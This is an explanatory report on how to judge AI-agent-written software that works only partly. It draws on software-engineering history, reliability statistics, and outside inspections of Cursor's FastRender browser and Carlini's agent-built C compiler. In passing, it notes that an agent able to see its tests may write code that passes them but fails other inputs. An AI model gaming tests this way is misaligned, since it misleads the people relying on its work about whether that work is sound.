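# The last twenty percent problem in judging what AI can do in software

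## What the last twenty percent problem claims

The last twenty percent problem in software is the gap between a program that visibly works and one that people can depend on. Suppose an AI system writes a small database that passes 950 of its 1,000 tests. All 50 failures come from one fault, which loses the newest record whenever the program closes, so nobody could yet rely on it to store data.

Programmers have complained about this gap in their own work for about fifty years. It has become a question about AI because AI systems now write whole compilers and command-line tools, and people judge the systems by those programs. Someone who sees only the 95% score will probably think the database is nearly finished and overrate the system that wrote it. Someone who sees only that the database is unusable may just as easily conclude that the system cannot write databases, even though it made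 only one mistake.

### How agents write programs and how people grade them

The AI systems here are agents, which are language models that run commands and edit files in a loop until they stop or someone stops them. The software around the model, called the harness, gives it tools, instructions, tests and feedback. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (February 2026), Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, describes a very simple harness in which a short script starts a new session of the model whenever one ends. Carlini put most of the effort into the tests and feedback, because an agent with a faulty test will work on the wrong problem.

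A test runs the program on a chosen input and compares the result with the right answer. A test suite is a collection of tests. Developers rerun the suite after each change to catch regressions, which are features that worked before the change and fail after it. An agent that can see the tests may write a program that passes them but fails on most other inputs, so benchmark designers often grade with hidden tests, which the agent never sees.

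They also have to pick a completion criterion, the rule for when a task counts as finished. An all-or-nothing rule fails the task if any test fails, while partial credit scores the share of tests passed. Yang, Lieret and colleagues (2026) report both kinds of score for *ProgramBench*, a benchmark in which agents rebuild existing programs, and warn that even one failed test can point to a fundamental flaw.

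Shared projects also require human approval. A programmer who wants to change the code submits a pull request, a proposed change for others to review. A maintainer decides whether to accept it and has to work with the result afterwards. Maintainers therefore care about things that a test suite seldom covers, such as whether the new code repeats something already in the project, or whether the next person will be able to understand it.

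In this report, a partial artifact is a program that visibly works on some inputs but that nobody has shown to meet its whole specification. The tail is what remains after the main functions work: rare faults, integration with other software, and upkeep. "Twenty percent" is a nickname for the tail, not a measured figure.

### From the ninety-ninety rule to the 80% problem

The best-known version of the idea is a joke. In 1985 Jon Bentley asked readers of his column in *Communications of the ACM*, a computing magazine, for advice that would fit on a bumper sticker. The replies he printed in *Bumper-Sticker Computer Science* include a rule he credits to Tom Cargill of Bell Labs: the first 90% of the code takes up the first 90% of the development time, and the last 10% takes up the other 90%. Bentley called it the "Rule of Credibility", but the Jargon File, a glossary of programmers' slang,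 lists it as the *Ninety-Ninety Rule*.

The shares add up to 180% because the first 90% is a share of the planned time, and the project overruns the plan. When nine tenths of the code exist, the team thinks it is 90% done, but half of the real time still lies ahead. Each line in the last tenth takes nine times as long as a line in the rest. The numbers come from a joke, and Bentley told readers to take every rule in the column with a grain of salt. But another rule in the column, from Mary Shaw of Carnegie-Mellon, suggests why the last part could take so long. Shaw's rule is that less than 10% of a system's code serves its ostensible purpose, which is mostly what a demonstration shows, while the rest handles input and output, checks data and does other housekeeping.

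Ten years before Bentley's column, Frederick Brooks, who had managed the development of IBM's Operating System/360, gave a more careful account in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975). Brooks starts from newspaper stories about two programmers in a garage who outdo large teams. He is willing to believe the stories, and asks what the pair has made. His answer is a *program*, which is complete in itself and ready for its author to run on the machine where the author wrote it.

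That program can become more useful in two ways. It becomes a *programming product* once anybody can run, test, repair and extend it. This requires generalized inputs, a large bank of test cases that probes their limits, and thorough documentation. By Brooks's rule of thumb, a programming product costs at least three times as much as a debugged program that does the same job. Alternatively, the program can become a component of a *programming system*, a set of programs that work together. Its inputs and outputs then have to match precisely defined interfaces, it has to stay within a budget of memory and computer time, and somebody has to test it with the other components in every expected combination. The number of combinations grows very fast, and Brooks again puts the cost at three times or more. A *programming systems product* meets both sets of requirements and costs nine times as much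 as the program in the garage.

Multiplying three by three is right only if the two kinds of work do not overlap. In a later restatement, reproduced in Ballew's (2021) review of the book, *The Mythical Man-Month*, Brooks describes both factors as estimates and the costs as essentially independent. If they are independent, the working program accounts for a ninth of the final cost and the remaining work for about 89%. Brooks also counts from a *debugged* program, so a program that still has faults has even more work left.

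Addy Osmani, who works on AI and developer tools at Google, applied the idea to AI-written code in December 2024. Osmani wrote in *The 70% problem* that people who are not engineers get 70% of the way surprisingly quickly with AI tools and then hit diminishing returns. They ask the tool to fix a small bug, the fix breaks something else, and repairing that creates two more problems. These new problems are called regressions. Osmani also described demos that impress investors but fail when real users try them. Within the month, *Worth Reading* (2024), a post on the networking site ipSpace.net, extended the warning to AI-written configurations for network devices.

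The 70% figure is an impression. Osmani (2025), in *Beyond Vibe Coding*, quotes it from a social media post by Peter Yang, who was reflecting on coding with AI as a non-engineer. The figure stood for about a year. Zed's *AI's 70% Problem* (2025), which announced a November session with Osmani, still described the final 30% as challenging as ever. Two months later, in *The 80% Problem in Agentic Coding*, Osmani allowed that the figure might now be 80% or more for certain kinds of projects.

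In that essay, Osmani also changed the diagnosis, saying that the errors had moved from syntax to concepts. A model misunderstands something early and builds a whole feature on the misunderstanding, and nobody notices until five pull requests later. Osmani also worried about "comprehension debt", Jeremy Twei's term for the growing gap in people's understanding of their own code. Osmani had merged a feature whose tests passed and three days later could not explain how it worked. Osmani thought 80% is often enough for personal projects and first versions of new products, but not for old codebases full of unwritten rules.

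These percentages aren't comparable because they measure different things. Cargill's 90% is a share of the code. The 70% in Osmani's book is a share of the requirements. In the 2026 essay, 80% is sometimes the share of code that agents write and sometimes the distance to a first usable version. A benchmark's 95% is a share of tests. The same program could pass 95% of its tests, meet 80% of its requirements and have incurred a ninth of its eventual cost.

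### Three claims under one name

*The 70% Problem*, a shorter statement on Osmani's website, says that an AI tool's first draft looks great and might even pass a few basic tests. It says the remaining 30% takes longer than the first 70% and requires judgment that AI cannot reliably supply. These are claims about measurement, effort and capability, and any of them can be true while the other two are false.

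The measurement claim is that the usual checks do not reach the tail. Few people dispute this in principle. Bentley's column quotes Edsger Dijkstra's remark that tests can show that bugs are present but never that they are absent, and it gives an example. In the early 1960s, Vic Vyssotsky spent a week making one routine in a Fortran compiler very fast, and introduced a bug in the process. The bug surfaced only two years later, because the compiler had not called that routine in more than 100,000 compilations.

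How often this matters is an open question. Researchers can investigate it by taking programs that passed the usual checks and examining them in another way, such as through new tests, a maintainer's review or a year of real use. For example, for METR's *Research Update* (2025), researchers at METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, read agents' pull requests by hand, including some that had passed their tests, and estimated how many minutes of human work each one still needed. If such reviews nearly always agreed with the tests, the measurement claim would be false for that kind of software. If they often disagreed, someone would still have to check that the stricter standard was sound. *Is ProgramBench Impossible?* argues that hidden tests can cover obscure behavior that an agent working only from the documentation and the running program might never come across, in which case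 a low score would partly reflect the choice of tests.

The effort claim is that the last part of the work takes more than its share of the effort. Cargill and Brooks both make this claim, and neither suggests that programmers are unable to do the work. Brooks observes that testing drags on because the last difficult bugs take longer to find than the first ones. Larry Bernstein of Bell Communications Research told Bentley that finding and fixing a bug in system testing takes three times the effort it would have taken the developer. Once the program is in the field, it takes ten times the system-testing effort, or thirty times the developer's. Bernstein's figures are also a rule of thumb.

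Testing the effort claim requires a record of the work that continues past the demonstration, until a customer or maintainer accepts the program. The test compares the work done before the main functions first worked with the work done after. If the later part is short, the claim is false for that project. The dividing point has to be fixed in advance, because moving it afterwards can produce almost any ratio. The result can also depend on whether effort is measured in machine hours or human hours. An agent that spends a week unattended on rare faults uses a lot of computing time but very little human attention.

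The effort claim can be made without claiming that models lack capability. A reader commenting on Osmani's 2026 essay says the gap has nothing to do with model capability and comes from the compounding effort of verification, with the economics changing at around 75 to 85%. The reader gives no data for these numbers, but the position is coherent, since a model could do the work and people could still need a lot of effort to check it.

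The capability claim is that the tail needs skills that the visible part does not. Marc Donner of IBM gave Bentley a comic version in which 80% of Donner's bugs were syntax errors, 80% of the rest were trivial logic errors, 80% of what then remained were pointer errors (mistakes about where data sits in memory), and the final 0.8% were hard. If the hard bugs differ in kind, a model could learn to handle the other 99.2% and be no closer to handling the hard ones. Osmani's candidates for the hard part include race conditions (timing faults that may show up only under heavy load), security holes behind plausible-looking code, and the places where a new module meets the rest of a system.

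A series of models that got steadily better at the visible part but did not improve on the tail, even with plenty of time and good feedback, would support the capability claim. A model that finished the tail once it had a larger budget or better tests would be evidence against the claim, because it already had the skill. One unfinished program can't settle this, because it can look the same whether the agent ran out of money, the tests gave no sign that anything was wrong, or the work was beyond the agent's ability.

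### The case for taking an unfinished program seriously

Carlini builds unfinished programs to learn what models "can just barely achieve today", as preparation for what models will later do reliably. For this purpose, a program's faults matter less than the fact that it exists at all. He gives the example of two successive models. The first wrote a compiler that passed large test suites but could not compile any large real project. The second wrote one that could build the Linux kernel, a task that had been part of the last twenty percent for the first model.

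Some arithmetic helps explain why this might happen. Researchers score repeated attempts with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k, the chance that all k succeed. If a model succeeds on half of its attempts, and the attempts are independent, its pass@10 is 99.9% and its pass^10 is 0.1%. If its success rate rises to 99%, pass@10 barely changes because it was already near 100%, but pass^10 rises to about 90%.

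A published demonstration usually shows only that a system succeeded at least once, since whoever publishes it can choose the best run. Marc Brooker (2026), a software engineer, thinks people should rarely use pass@k, the "at least once" measure, and should justify it carefully when they do. Users who see one success in ten tries conclude that the product is junk, and their tasks often have several steps that all have to work. His advice seems right for anyone deciding whether to rely on an agent now. But pass@k has some value for forecasters, because an agent becomes likely to succeed at least once well before it becomes likely to succeed every time. A lucky run can therefore be an early sign of reliable success.

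It is an early sign only if success rates later rise in the tail as well, and the capability claim is that they won't. People close to the tools disagree about this. Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, bets that models will get better at writing clean code and at repairing existing code. Osmani, who quotes Cherny, agrees that the faults will shrink but doubts that they will disappear, because he thinks they come from how these systems approach problems. Neither offers measurements to support his view.

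Pointing out that people still complained about the tail after the figure rose from 70% to 80% doesn't help much either. The *Ninety-Ninety Rule* entry also records a law, attributed to the early British computer scientist Douglas Hartree, that the time left to complete a project tends to become constant. Something similar could happen with agents. If people give each better model a larger program to write, the last part will be unfinished every year, however fast the models improve.

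## Estimating how many faults remain in a program that works

Research on software projects describes a serious counterpart to Hartree's law, the "90% syndrome", in which a project is reported as about 90% finished for much of its life. Abdel-Hamid (1988), in *Understanding the "90% Syndrome" in Software Project Management*, looked for the cause with a simulation based on a NASA software project. In the simulation, the syndrome arose because people both underestimated the job and couldn't see clearly how much of it they had done.

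Suppose a team budgets 1,000 hours for a job that will take 2,000, and measures its progress by the hours it has used. After 900 hours it reports 90%, though the true figure is 45%. The team then notices more work and raises the budget a little at a time, so the reported figure stays in the nineties for the remaining 1,100 hours. A better estimate would have prevented this, and so would a better view of the work, because the team would have noticed at 900 hours that less than half of the program existed.

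A test score can mislead in a similar way, because it leaves out whatever the tests do not cover. It helps to estimate instead how many faults remain and how often they will affect users. A fault here is a mistake in the code, and a failure is an occasion when the program does the wrong thing. One fault can cause thousands of failures, or none if nobody gives the program the input that triggers it.

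### What a clean run of tests can show

Suppose a program passes all n of its tests, the best possible result, and that each use fails independently with the same probability p. The chance of n passes is then (1 − p)^n. A long run of passes would be very unlikely if p were large, so it is evidence against large values of p. Statisticians conventionally reject values of p that would produce such a run less than 5% of the time, so the largest value they keep satisfies (1 − p)^n = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so the upper limit on p is about 3/n.

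For 770 passed tests, the limit is about 0.39%, or one failure in every 257 uses. At that rate, someone who runs the program twice a week might see a failure every two and a half years, while a company that runs it 10,000 times a day might see 39 a day.

The rule only works if the tests are a fair sample of real use. Tests the agent could see are not a fair sample, because it can pass them all whatever the value of p. Even hidden tests stop being a fair sample once someone tells the agent which ones failed and lets it try again.

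Most test suites also aren't designed as samples. Cobb and Mills (1990), in *Engineering Software Under Statistical Quality-Control*, distinguish coverage testing, which tries to reach every path through the program, from usage testing, which draws tests at random in proportion to what users are expected to do. Only usage testing fits the 3/n rule. A coverage suite might contain forty tests of an option nobody uses and one of the operation everybody uses all day, so its score could be far too low or far too high. There may also be no single right sample. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that the same operating system can be much more reliable at one site than at another. They knew of no way to predict a program's reliability in one environment from tests in another.

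### A few faults cause most of the failures

The 3/n rule gives a program a single failure rate, but that rate is the sum of contributions from many faults, and some contribute thousands of times more than others. The classic evidence comes from Ed Adams, who published a study of nine of IBM's most widely used software products in 1984. According to Cobb and Mills, Adams examined every failure report on these products for several years and traced each one to its origin. Their summary of the data groups the faults by how long one user would wait, on average, between failures from the same fault. These are the averages for the nine products:

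| Average wait between failures | Share of faults | Share of failures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5,000 years | 33.4% | 0.8% |
| 1,580 years | 28.2% | 2.1% |
| 500 years | 18.7% | 4.4% |
| 158 years | 10.6% | 7.9% |
| 50 years | 5.2% | 12.3% |
| 15.8 years | 2.5% | 18.7% |
| 5 years | 1.0% | 23.7% |
| 1.58 years | 0.4% | 30.0% |

The last column is each group's share of faults divided by its wait, scaled so that the column adds up to 100%. The two rarest groups hold 61.6% of the faults but cause 2.9% of the failures, while the two most common groups hold 1.4% of the faults and cause 53.7% of the failures. The nine products were very similar, with the rarest group holding between 31% and 35% of the faults in each.

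A fault that appears once in 5,000 years of use can be observed much sooner when many customers run the same product. With 5,000 customers, a fault of this rarest kind will turn up about once a year somewhere among them. So a fault that hardly matters to any one user can still regularly bring complaints to the people who maintain the program.

Suppose a program has 1,000 faults in the proportions shown in the table. One user would meet about 8.4 failures a year. Fixing the 14 most common faults would cut that to 3.9, while fixing the 616 rarest would only cut it to 8.2. If somebody fixed each fault as it appeared, the user would find only seven or eight faults in a year, and the failure rate would fall to about 6.8 a year.

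After that year the program fails roughly every eight weeks, which is tolerable for many purposes, but it still contains more than 990 faults. Someone who had only used it would probably guess far too few, while someone who had only seen a list of the faults would probably conclude, wrongly, that the program was unusable. The second mistake is easy to make with AI-written programs, because a determined reviewer can list many faults without showing that any user would ever meet them. Adams concluded that a typical user of old code should mostly wait until a fault causes trouble before having it fixed, partly because fixes introduce faults of their own.

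The table measures how often failures happen, not how much harm they do, so a misprinted page counts the same as a lost database. Downtime is a closer measure of harm, and Boehm and Basili (2001) say in *Software Defect Reduction Top 10 List* that about 90% of it comes from at most 10% of the defects (their word for faults). They also mention an analysis of nine large IBM products in which 0.3% of the defects accounted for about 90% of the downtime. They don't name the analysis, but if it is Adams's, the figure is hard to reconcile with the table, where the most common 0.4% of faults cause 30% of the failures. Both could be right if those failures stopped the machines for much longer than the others did.

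Some faults also take much more work to repair than others. Boehm and Basili estimate that software projects spend 40 to 50% of their effort on avoidable rework, and that 20% of the defects cause about 80% of this rework, though perhaps less than 80% in small systems. One of the two main causes they give, also familiar from demonstrations, is that developers design for the normal case, and the unusual cases they add later break the program's basic structure. Two programs with 50 known faults each could therefore need very different amounts of work, depending on whether any of the faults are in the design.

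### How testing time limits the failure rate

A new program doesn't have the years of failure reports that Adams had, so nobody knows how often each of its faults will cause a failure. In *A Conservative Theory for Long Term Reliability Growth Prediction*, Bishop and Bloomfield (1996) derived a worst-case limit using only the number of faults at the start, N, and the testing time, t.

They assume that people use the program in the same way throughout, that testers correct each fault the first time it causes a failure, and that a correction doesn't affect the other faults. A fault that causes failures at a rate of r per hour then has a probability of exp(−rt) of staying hidden through t hours of testing. If it stays hidden, it continues to cause failures at rate r; otherwise, it has been removed. On average, it therefore contributes r × exp(−rt) to the failure rate after testing.

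This contribution is small for very common faults and for very rare ones. After 1,000 hours of testing, a fault that causes a failure every 100 hours has almost certainly gone, since its chance of surviving is about 1 in 22,000. A fault that causes one every 100,000 hours has probably survived, but it adds only 0.00001 failures an hour. The derivative of r × exp(−rt) with respect to r is (1 − rt) × exp(−rt), which is zero when r = 1/t. The contribution is therefore largest for a fault that causes, on average, one failure in the time spent testing. That maximum is 1/(e × t), where e is about 2.718, so N faults together contribute at most N/(e × t).

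With 100 faults and 1,000 hours of testing, the limit is 100/2,718, or about 0.037 failures an hour, which is one failure every 27 hours. Because t is in the denominator, each halving of the limit requires doubling the total testing time, first to 2,000 hours and then to 4,000. This version of the effort claim can be derived instead of drawn from experience, and it holds even when every fault is easy to fix. Starting with 50 faults instead of 100 would also halve the limit.

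The limit can be far above the real failure rate, since a program only reaches it if all N faults have the worst possible rate. Bishop and Bloomfield calculate that the limit is about 4.2 times too high if the faults are spread evenly over five orders of magnitude, and they expect it to be within a factor of ten for most realistic software. It can be much further off early in a program's life. For the imaginary program with 1,000 faults in Adams's proportions, the limit after one year of use is 368 failures a year, while the real figure would be about 7. After 100 years of use, which might be 100 users for one year, the limit is 3.7 and the real figure about 1. So the formula isn't much help with a program that has hardly run, but it becomes useful for one with many users.

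Bishop and Bloomfield compared the limit with real failure records. In an experiment with three versions of one program, with 31 distinct faults between them, most of the waits between failures were longer than the predicted minimum. One was far shorter because of a fault that a correction had introduced. For a family of telephone switches, the average wait sometimes exceeded the minimum by more than ten times. In an older set of failure data, the average wait sometimes fell below the minimum, which shows that the "worst case" can be wrong when its assumptions don't hold. They think this happened because the way people used the software kept changing.

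### What testing alone cannot establish

In real projects, testing can improve reliability even less than the formula suggests. Littlewood and Strigini report figures from testing a command and control system. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, the total running time grew almost twelvefold, from 6,380 units to 74,364, while the estimated average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold, from 289 units to 1,054.

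These figures also allow a rough estimate of how many faults remained undiscovered. After the 130th failure, the running time was about 70 times the average wait for the next one. Under Bishop and Bloomfield's assumptions, this ratio can't exceed N/e, where N is the initial number of faults, so N must have been at least 70 × 2.718, or about 190. The 130 failures can have exposed at most 130 faults, so 60 or more remained.

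Testers learn even less once the failures stop. Littlewood and Strigini consider an observer who starts with no opinion about a program's failure rate and then watches it run for a time t0 without a failure. For this observer, the chance that the program runs for a further time t without failing is t0/(t + t0). So after 1,000 hours without a failure, the program has a 50% chance of running another 1,000 hours without one, but only a 10% chance of running another 9,000.

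That makes very high reliability practically impossible to demonstrate by running the program. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, consider a system that must have at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. At that limit, it would fail on average once in 10 billion hours, so testers would wait about 1.1 million years to see a failure with one copy, or 114 years with 10,000 copies. Few people would require a compiler or a command-line tool to be this reliable, but flight control software needs another kind of evidence, such as a mathematical proof that the code meets its specification.

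A good record on earlier projects is weaker evidence than it looks. Littlewood and Strigini put the chance that a method of building software will succeed next time at (n + 1)/(n + 2), if it has succeeded n times out of n and the observer began with no opinion. An agent that had written ten reliable programs out of ten would have a 92% chance of making the next one reliable. Even this estimate assumes the next program is the same kind of job as the first ten, and Littlewood and Strigini knew of no convincing way to measure how similar two software projects are.

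### Guessing the number of faults from the ones already found

Bishop and Bloomfield's formula needs a value for N, which nobody knows. In several of their comparisons, they took the number of known faults and added half again. However, a program in which testers have already found many faults doesn't necessarily have many left.

Fenton and Ohlsson (2000), in *Quantitative analysis of faults and failures in a complex software system*, tested this idea on two releases of a large telecommunications system. The first release had 1,669 faults in 140 modules (separate parts of the program), and the second had 3,646 in 246. A small number of modules held most of the faults. But the modules with many known faults before release tended to have few failures afterwards, while those that had looked clean tended to have more. Pipitone (2009) summarizes the study in *Paper* and quotes its conclusion that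 the number of faults found before release, relative to a module's size, is "worse than nothing" as a guide to the module's quality. A high number was more likely to reflect thorough testing.

Later studies disagree. Andersson and Runeson (2007), in *A replicated quantitative analysis of fault distributions in complex software systems*, repeated the work on three other telecommunications projects and found that modules with many faults in one phase of testing also had many in the next. Galinac Grbac, Runeson and Huljenić (2013), in *A Second Replicated Quantitative Analysis of Fault Distributions in Complex Software Systems*, found the same pattern in five releases of another system. They note that neither earlier study had data on how much effort went into testing each module. Without such data, nobody can tell whether testers found many faults in a module because it was bad or because they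 examined it closely.

An agent's log has the same problem. A record of 500 bugs found and fixed might come from a careful agent with excellent tests, or from one that wrote very poor code. The number of bugs is informative only if we also know how much testing it took to find them. If 1,000 hours of varied testing turned up forty faults and the next 1,000 hours turned up two, the program is probably getting better.

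The studies agree that faults cluster. Boehm and Basili report that 20% of the modules typically hold between 60 and 90% of the defects, with a median of about 80%, and that about half of the modules have none. Someone who judges a large program by reading a few pieces of it can therefore easily miss the bad modules. If a fifth of the modules are bad and a reviewer reads five at random, there is about a one-in-three chance that all five are good. There is also no dependable way to pick out the bad ones beforehand. Boehm and Basili list size among the warning signs, but Galinac Grbac and colleagues found that measures of size did not usefully predict which modules would have faults.

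### Where agent-written code may differ

All of these figures come from code that people wrote, much of it for large commercial products that stayed in service for years. Adams's table describes programs that IBM had already tested and released. Testing removes the common faults first, which is one reason rare ones make up so much of the table. A program that an agent has just finished may still have many common faults, and if it does, it would be a mistake to assume that most of its faults will never matter.

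The faults in agent-written code may also follow a different pattern. An agent that works toward a test suite may produce features that almost always work if they are tested and don't work at all if they aren't. The average failure rate would then be nearly meaningless, because most users would see no failures, while anyone who needed one of the broken features would see a failure every time.

Mistakes that several programs share are another reason for caution. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment by Knight and Leveson, who obtained 27 versions of one program and ran them all on a million inputs. The versions failed on average on 0.07% of the inputs. If their failures had been unrelated, any two versions would have failed together about once in two million inputs. They failed together much more often, partly because some inputs are harder than others for everyone, according to Littlewood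 and Strigini. Copies of one language model have far more in common than different human programmers do, so agreement among several agents is probably weaker evidence than agreement among several people. Passing tests are probably also weaker evidence when one agent writes both the program and its tests, since it can build the same misunderstanding into both.

The assumption that fixes introduce no new faults also needs checking. If each fix introduces half a new fault on average, 100 original faults lead to 50 more, then 25, and so on, for a total of 200. In the long run this roughly doubles the limit on the failure rate. If each fix introduces one or more new faults, the process never ends, as Osmani described happening to people who ask an AI tool for one small repair after another. Anyone with an agent's log can estimate which case applies by counting how many of its fixes caused regressions.

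Agents could have an advantage in testing time. The formula uses total hours of testing, and testers can get 1,000 hours by running 100 copies of a program for ten hours each, with an agent repairing the faults as they appear. Doubling the testing time may then require only more computing power. But Butler and Finelli point out that somebody also has to determine whether each answer is right, which often takes longer than producing it. When an agent rebuilds an existing program, the old program can serve as a reference, and a script can compare the two programs' outputs and report any difference. When the agent builds something new, there may be nothing to compare it with, and a person may have to judge the answers one at a time.

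## Inspecting a demonstration built by agents

A company that publishes an agent-written program seldom publishes the hours of testing or the failure records required for those estimates. Outsiders get a description, a video or a few screenshots, and sometimes a link to the code. In early 2026, outside programmers downloaded and tried the code from two such projects, a web browser and a compiler. Their reports suggest what to look for.

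### A browser that did not compile

FastRender is a browser from Cursor, a startup that makes coding tools. Wilson Lin reported in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* that agents spent close to a week "building a web browser from scratch" and wrote over a million lines of code in 1,000 files. Some agents planned tasks, others carried them out, and a judge agent decided at the end of each cycle whether to continue. Michael Truell, Cursor's chief executive, posted that the browser "kind of works". Goldman (2026) reported in *Cursor used a swarm of AI agents powered by OpenAI* that the post drew over 6 million views.

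Lin's figures measure how much the agents wrote and how long they worked, not which web pages the browser displayed correctly. Two days after the announcement, a programmer who goes by embedding-shapes (2026) reported in *Cursor's latest "browser experiment" implied success without evidence* that an attempt to compile the code ended with 34 errors. There were no build instructions and no version marked as working. embedding-shapes could not find a commit (a saved change to the code) among the last 100 that compiled cleanly, and suspected that the browser had never compiled.

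That suspicion probably went too far. Lin gave an explanation a week later to the programmer Simon Willison, who published highlights in *Wilson Lin on FastRender* (2026). At the peak, about 2,000 agents worked at once and made thousands of commits an hour. Requiring every commit to compile would have left the agents waiting for one another much of the time, so the harness let them commit small errors. Lin said that agents fixed these within a few commits and that the error rate stayed stable.

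Even when the error rate is stable, almost no version may compile. Suppose each commit introduces one error on average, and each error lasts for five commits. The code contains about five errors at any moment. If the errors arise independently, the chance that a given version has none is e^−5, or about 0.7%. Someone who checks 100 versions will probably find no clean one, even though the agents fix every error promptly. At the peak commit rate, 100 commits cover only a few minutes of work.

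The failed builds showed that nobody had stopped the agents and tidied up before publishing, but Cursor soon did. By January 19 the project had build instructions. Willison (2026) followed them and got a working browser window, which he described in a post also called *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*. Google's home page looked mostly right, apart from badly styled buttons and a huge plus sign near one of them. On Willison's own site, a closing quotation mark appeared several times instead of once. He was impressed, and surprised to see something this capable so soon.

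By January 19, the agents had produced something usable, so anyone who had decided three days earlier that they had nothing would have been wrong by then. But a user who wanted a browser would have been disappointed on either date, because JavaScript, the language that makes web pages interactive, did not work. The agents were still writing the part that runs it, and one of them had added a switch for that part and left it off. Lin showed Willison pages from GitHub, Wikipedia and CNN, which were usable but a little slow. A screenshot of a news article can look much the same without JavaScript, but many web applications, such as email and maps, depend on it. Jonas Nelle, another Cursor engineer, told Goldman that he wouldn't delete Chrome for the agents' browser. Lin said the team had built it to study how large numbers of agents work together and had never meant it for real use.

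### What "from scratch" left out

FastRender also contained code that the agents had not written, including Skia to draw graphics, HarfBuzz to arrange letters into text, and Taffy to work out where some of the boxes on a page should go. Willison thought Skia and HarfBuzz were obvious choices, but one would expect a browser built "from scratch" to do Taffy's job itself. Lin agreed that the agents should perhaps have written some of these parts, but pointed out that their instructions had not said which ones. One agent had also added QuickJS, an existing JavaScript engine, instead of waiting for other agents to finish their own.

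Willison had earlier taken the obvious display faults as a sign that FastRender was not just a wrapper around an existing browser engine. That seems right, but the faults only rule out borrowing a whole engine. A browser can misplace quotation marks and still use Taffy to lay out columns. The list of dependencies is better evidence of what was borrowed, and it takes a few minutes to read.

Within two weeks, embedding-shape had also built a browser, using a single agent. *One Human + One Agent = One Browser From Scratch in 20K LOC* gives the rules: three days, no outside Rust libraries (both browsers are written in the programming language Rust), and only commonly available operating system libraries. The result had about 20,000 lines, of which some 6,000 were just for Windows and macOS. Willison (2026), in *One Human + One Agent = One Browser From Scratch*, opened his own site in it, and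 everything was in the right place except for one missing image. He put FastRender at about 1.6 million lines, 80 times as many as the single-agent browser.

The comparison shows that a browser can render a legible page with only about 20,000 lines of code, so the screenshots were no evidence for what the rest of FastRender's million lines did. To find out, someone would have to try pages that use more of the web's features, or run one of the public test collections for web standards on both browsers. It doesn't follow that 79 of every 80 lines in FastRender were useless, because its agents were also working on a JavaScript engine and on many details of page styling that one blog may never need. The smaller project also had an engineer steering it, while Lin's team could only start and stop the agents.

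### A compiler with its faults listed

The claims about Carlini's compiler, which came out in February, were much more specific. A compiler translates source code, in this case C, into instructions that a processor can run. Sixteen agents running Claude Opus 4.6 wrote it in two weeks without internet access. They produced 100,000 lines of Rust in nearly 2,000 sessions, which cost just under $20,000. Carlini reported that the compiler could build version 6.9 of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, for x86, ARM and RISC-V processors. It could also compile the databases SQLite and PostgreSQL and the game Doom, and it passed 99% of the tests in most compiler test suites.

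He also published a list of faults in Claude's compiler. An x86 computer can start up in an old 16-bit mode, and the Linux boot code for that mode must fit into 32 KB. Claude's compiler could produce correct 16-bit code, but its output took up more than 60 KB, so the compiler calls GCC, an existing free compiler, for this step. It didn't need GCC for this on ARM or RISC-V.

The compiler's other gaps were larger. A compiler's output normally goes through an assembler, which turns it into machine code, and then a linker, which joins the pieces into one program. The agents had started writing both tools, but their versions were still buggy, and Carlini's demonstration video used GCC's assembler and linker. The compiled programs ran more slowly than those GCC produced with all its optimizations switched off. Carlini tried hard to fix several of these problems but mostly couldn't, because new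 features and bug fixes often broke things that had worked.

### Who wrote the tests

The agents could see the tests, so the 99% pass rate does not estimate how often the compiler will succeed on new code. Each agent picked a failing test and worked on it. Once the suite reached 99%, the agents moved on to small open-source projects and then to the Linux 6.9 kernel. The kernel was also a target, so the compiler's success in building it is weak evidence of how it would do on another large program.

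The tests mattered so much because a large program has almost no chance of coming out right the first time. If each of the compiler's 351 source files had a 99% chance of being correct, the chance that all of them were correct would be 0.99^351, or 2.9% (Shape of Code, *Investigating an LLM generated C compiler*, 2026). The agents got as far as they did by repeatedly testing and repairing, so faults the tests didn't cover had little chance of being repaired.

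People had written many of those tests. Carlini looked for good test suites, wrote scripts that checked whether open-source projects built correctly, and added new tests when he saw the agents making mistakes. InfoQ's *Sixteen Claude Agents Built a C Compiler without Human Intervention... Almost* quotes a commenter who called the project no small feat but noted that an engineer had to "constantly redesign tests" and find a way out when all 16 agents got stuck on the same bug.

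The 16 agents got stuck on the Linux kernel. A test suite has hundreds of separate tests, so each agent can work on a different failure, but the kernel is a single program that either starts or doesn't. Every agent ran into the same bug, fixed it, and overwrote the others' fixes.

Carlini solved this by using GCC as a reference program. A script compiled most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, with GCC and the rest with Claude's compiler. If the mixed kernel worked, the files compiled with Claude's compiler were probably fine. If it failed, at least one of them was miscompiled, and the script could recompile some of them with GCC and test again. A common kernel configuration has 2,844 C files, so if one is bad, halving the group of suspect files each time finds it in about 12 builds. Because the groups were random, different agents found different bugs and could work in parallel again.

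Some pairs of files failed only when Claude's compiler had compiled both files, and worked when it had compiled just one. There are about 4 million possible pairs, too many to test one by one, so Carlini used delta debugging, which keeps removing files from a failing group as long as the failure remains, until only the files that cause it are left.

This worked because GCC could already compile every file correctly, so the project is weaker evidence about programs that have no such reference.

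### What outsiders found in the compiler

Within hours of the release, someone reported that the compiler could not compile "hello world", the traditional first program that prints a greeting. The example came from the project's own instructions. According to harshanu.space's *CCC vs GCC* (2026), the compiler failed on fresh Fedora and Ubuntu systems because it didn't look in the right place for two standard files that normally come with a C compiler. The bug report drew over 200 comments, some of them joking that programmers' jobs were safe.

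The fault was a missing search path, an integration error that revealed very little about whether the agents could write a compiler. Someone soon got the example to work on another system. The bug report was still open on February 8, but four days later *Evaluating Claude’s C Compiler Against GCC* (2026) described small programs that used the same standard header and compiled without this error. Either somebody had corrected the path, or that machine kept the files where the compiler looked for them. Trying the example once on a clean machine before the release would have caught the fault.

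The small programs gave the same results in nearly every case whether compiled with Claude's compiler or GCC, down to the last digit of the floating-point arithmetic. But unlike GCC's machine code, Claude's repeatedly moved values to memory and back when they could have stayed in the processor, and it still contained a message from a block of code that could never run.

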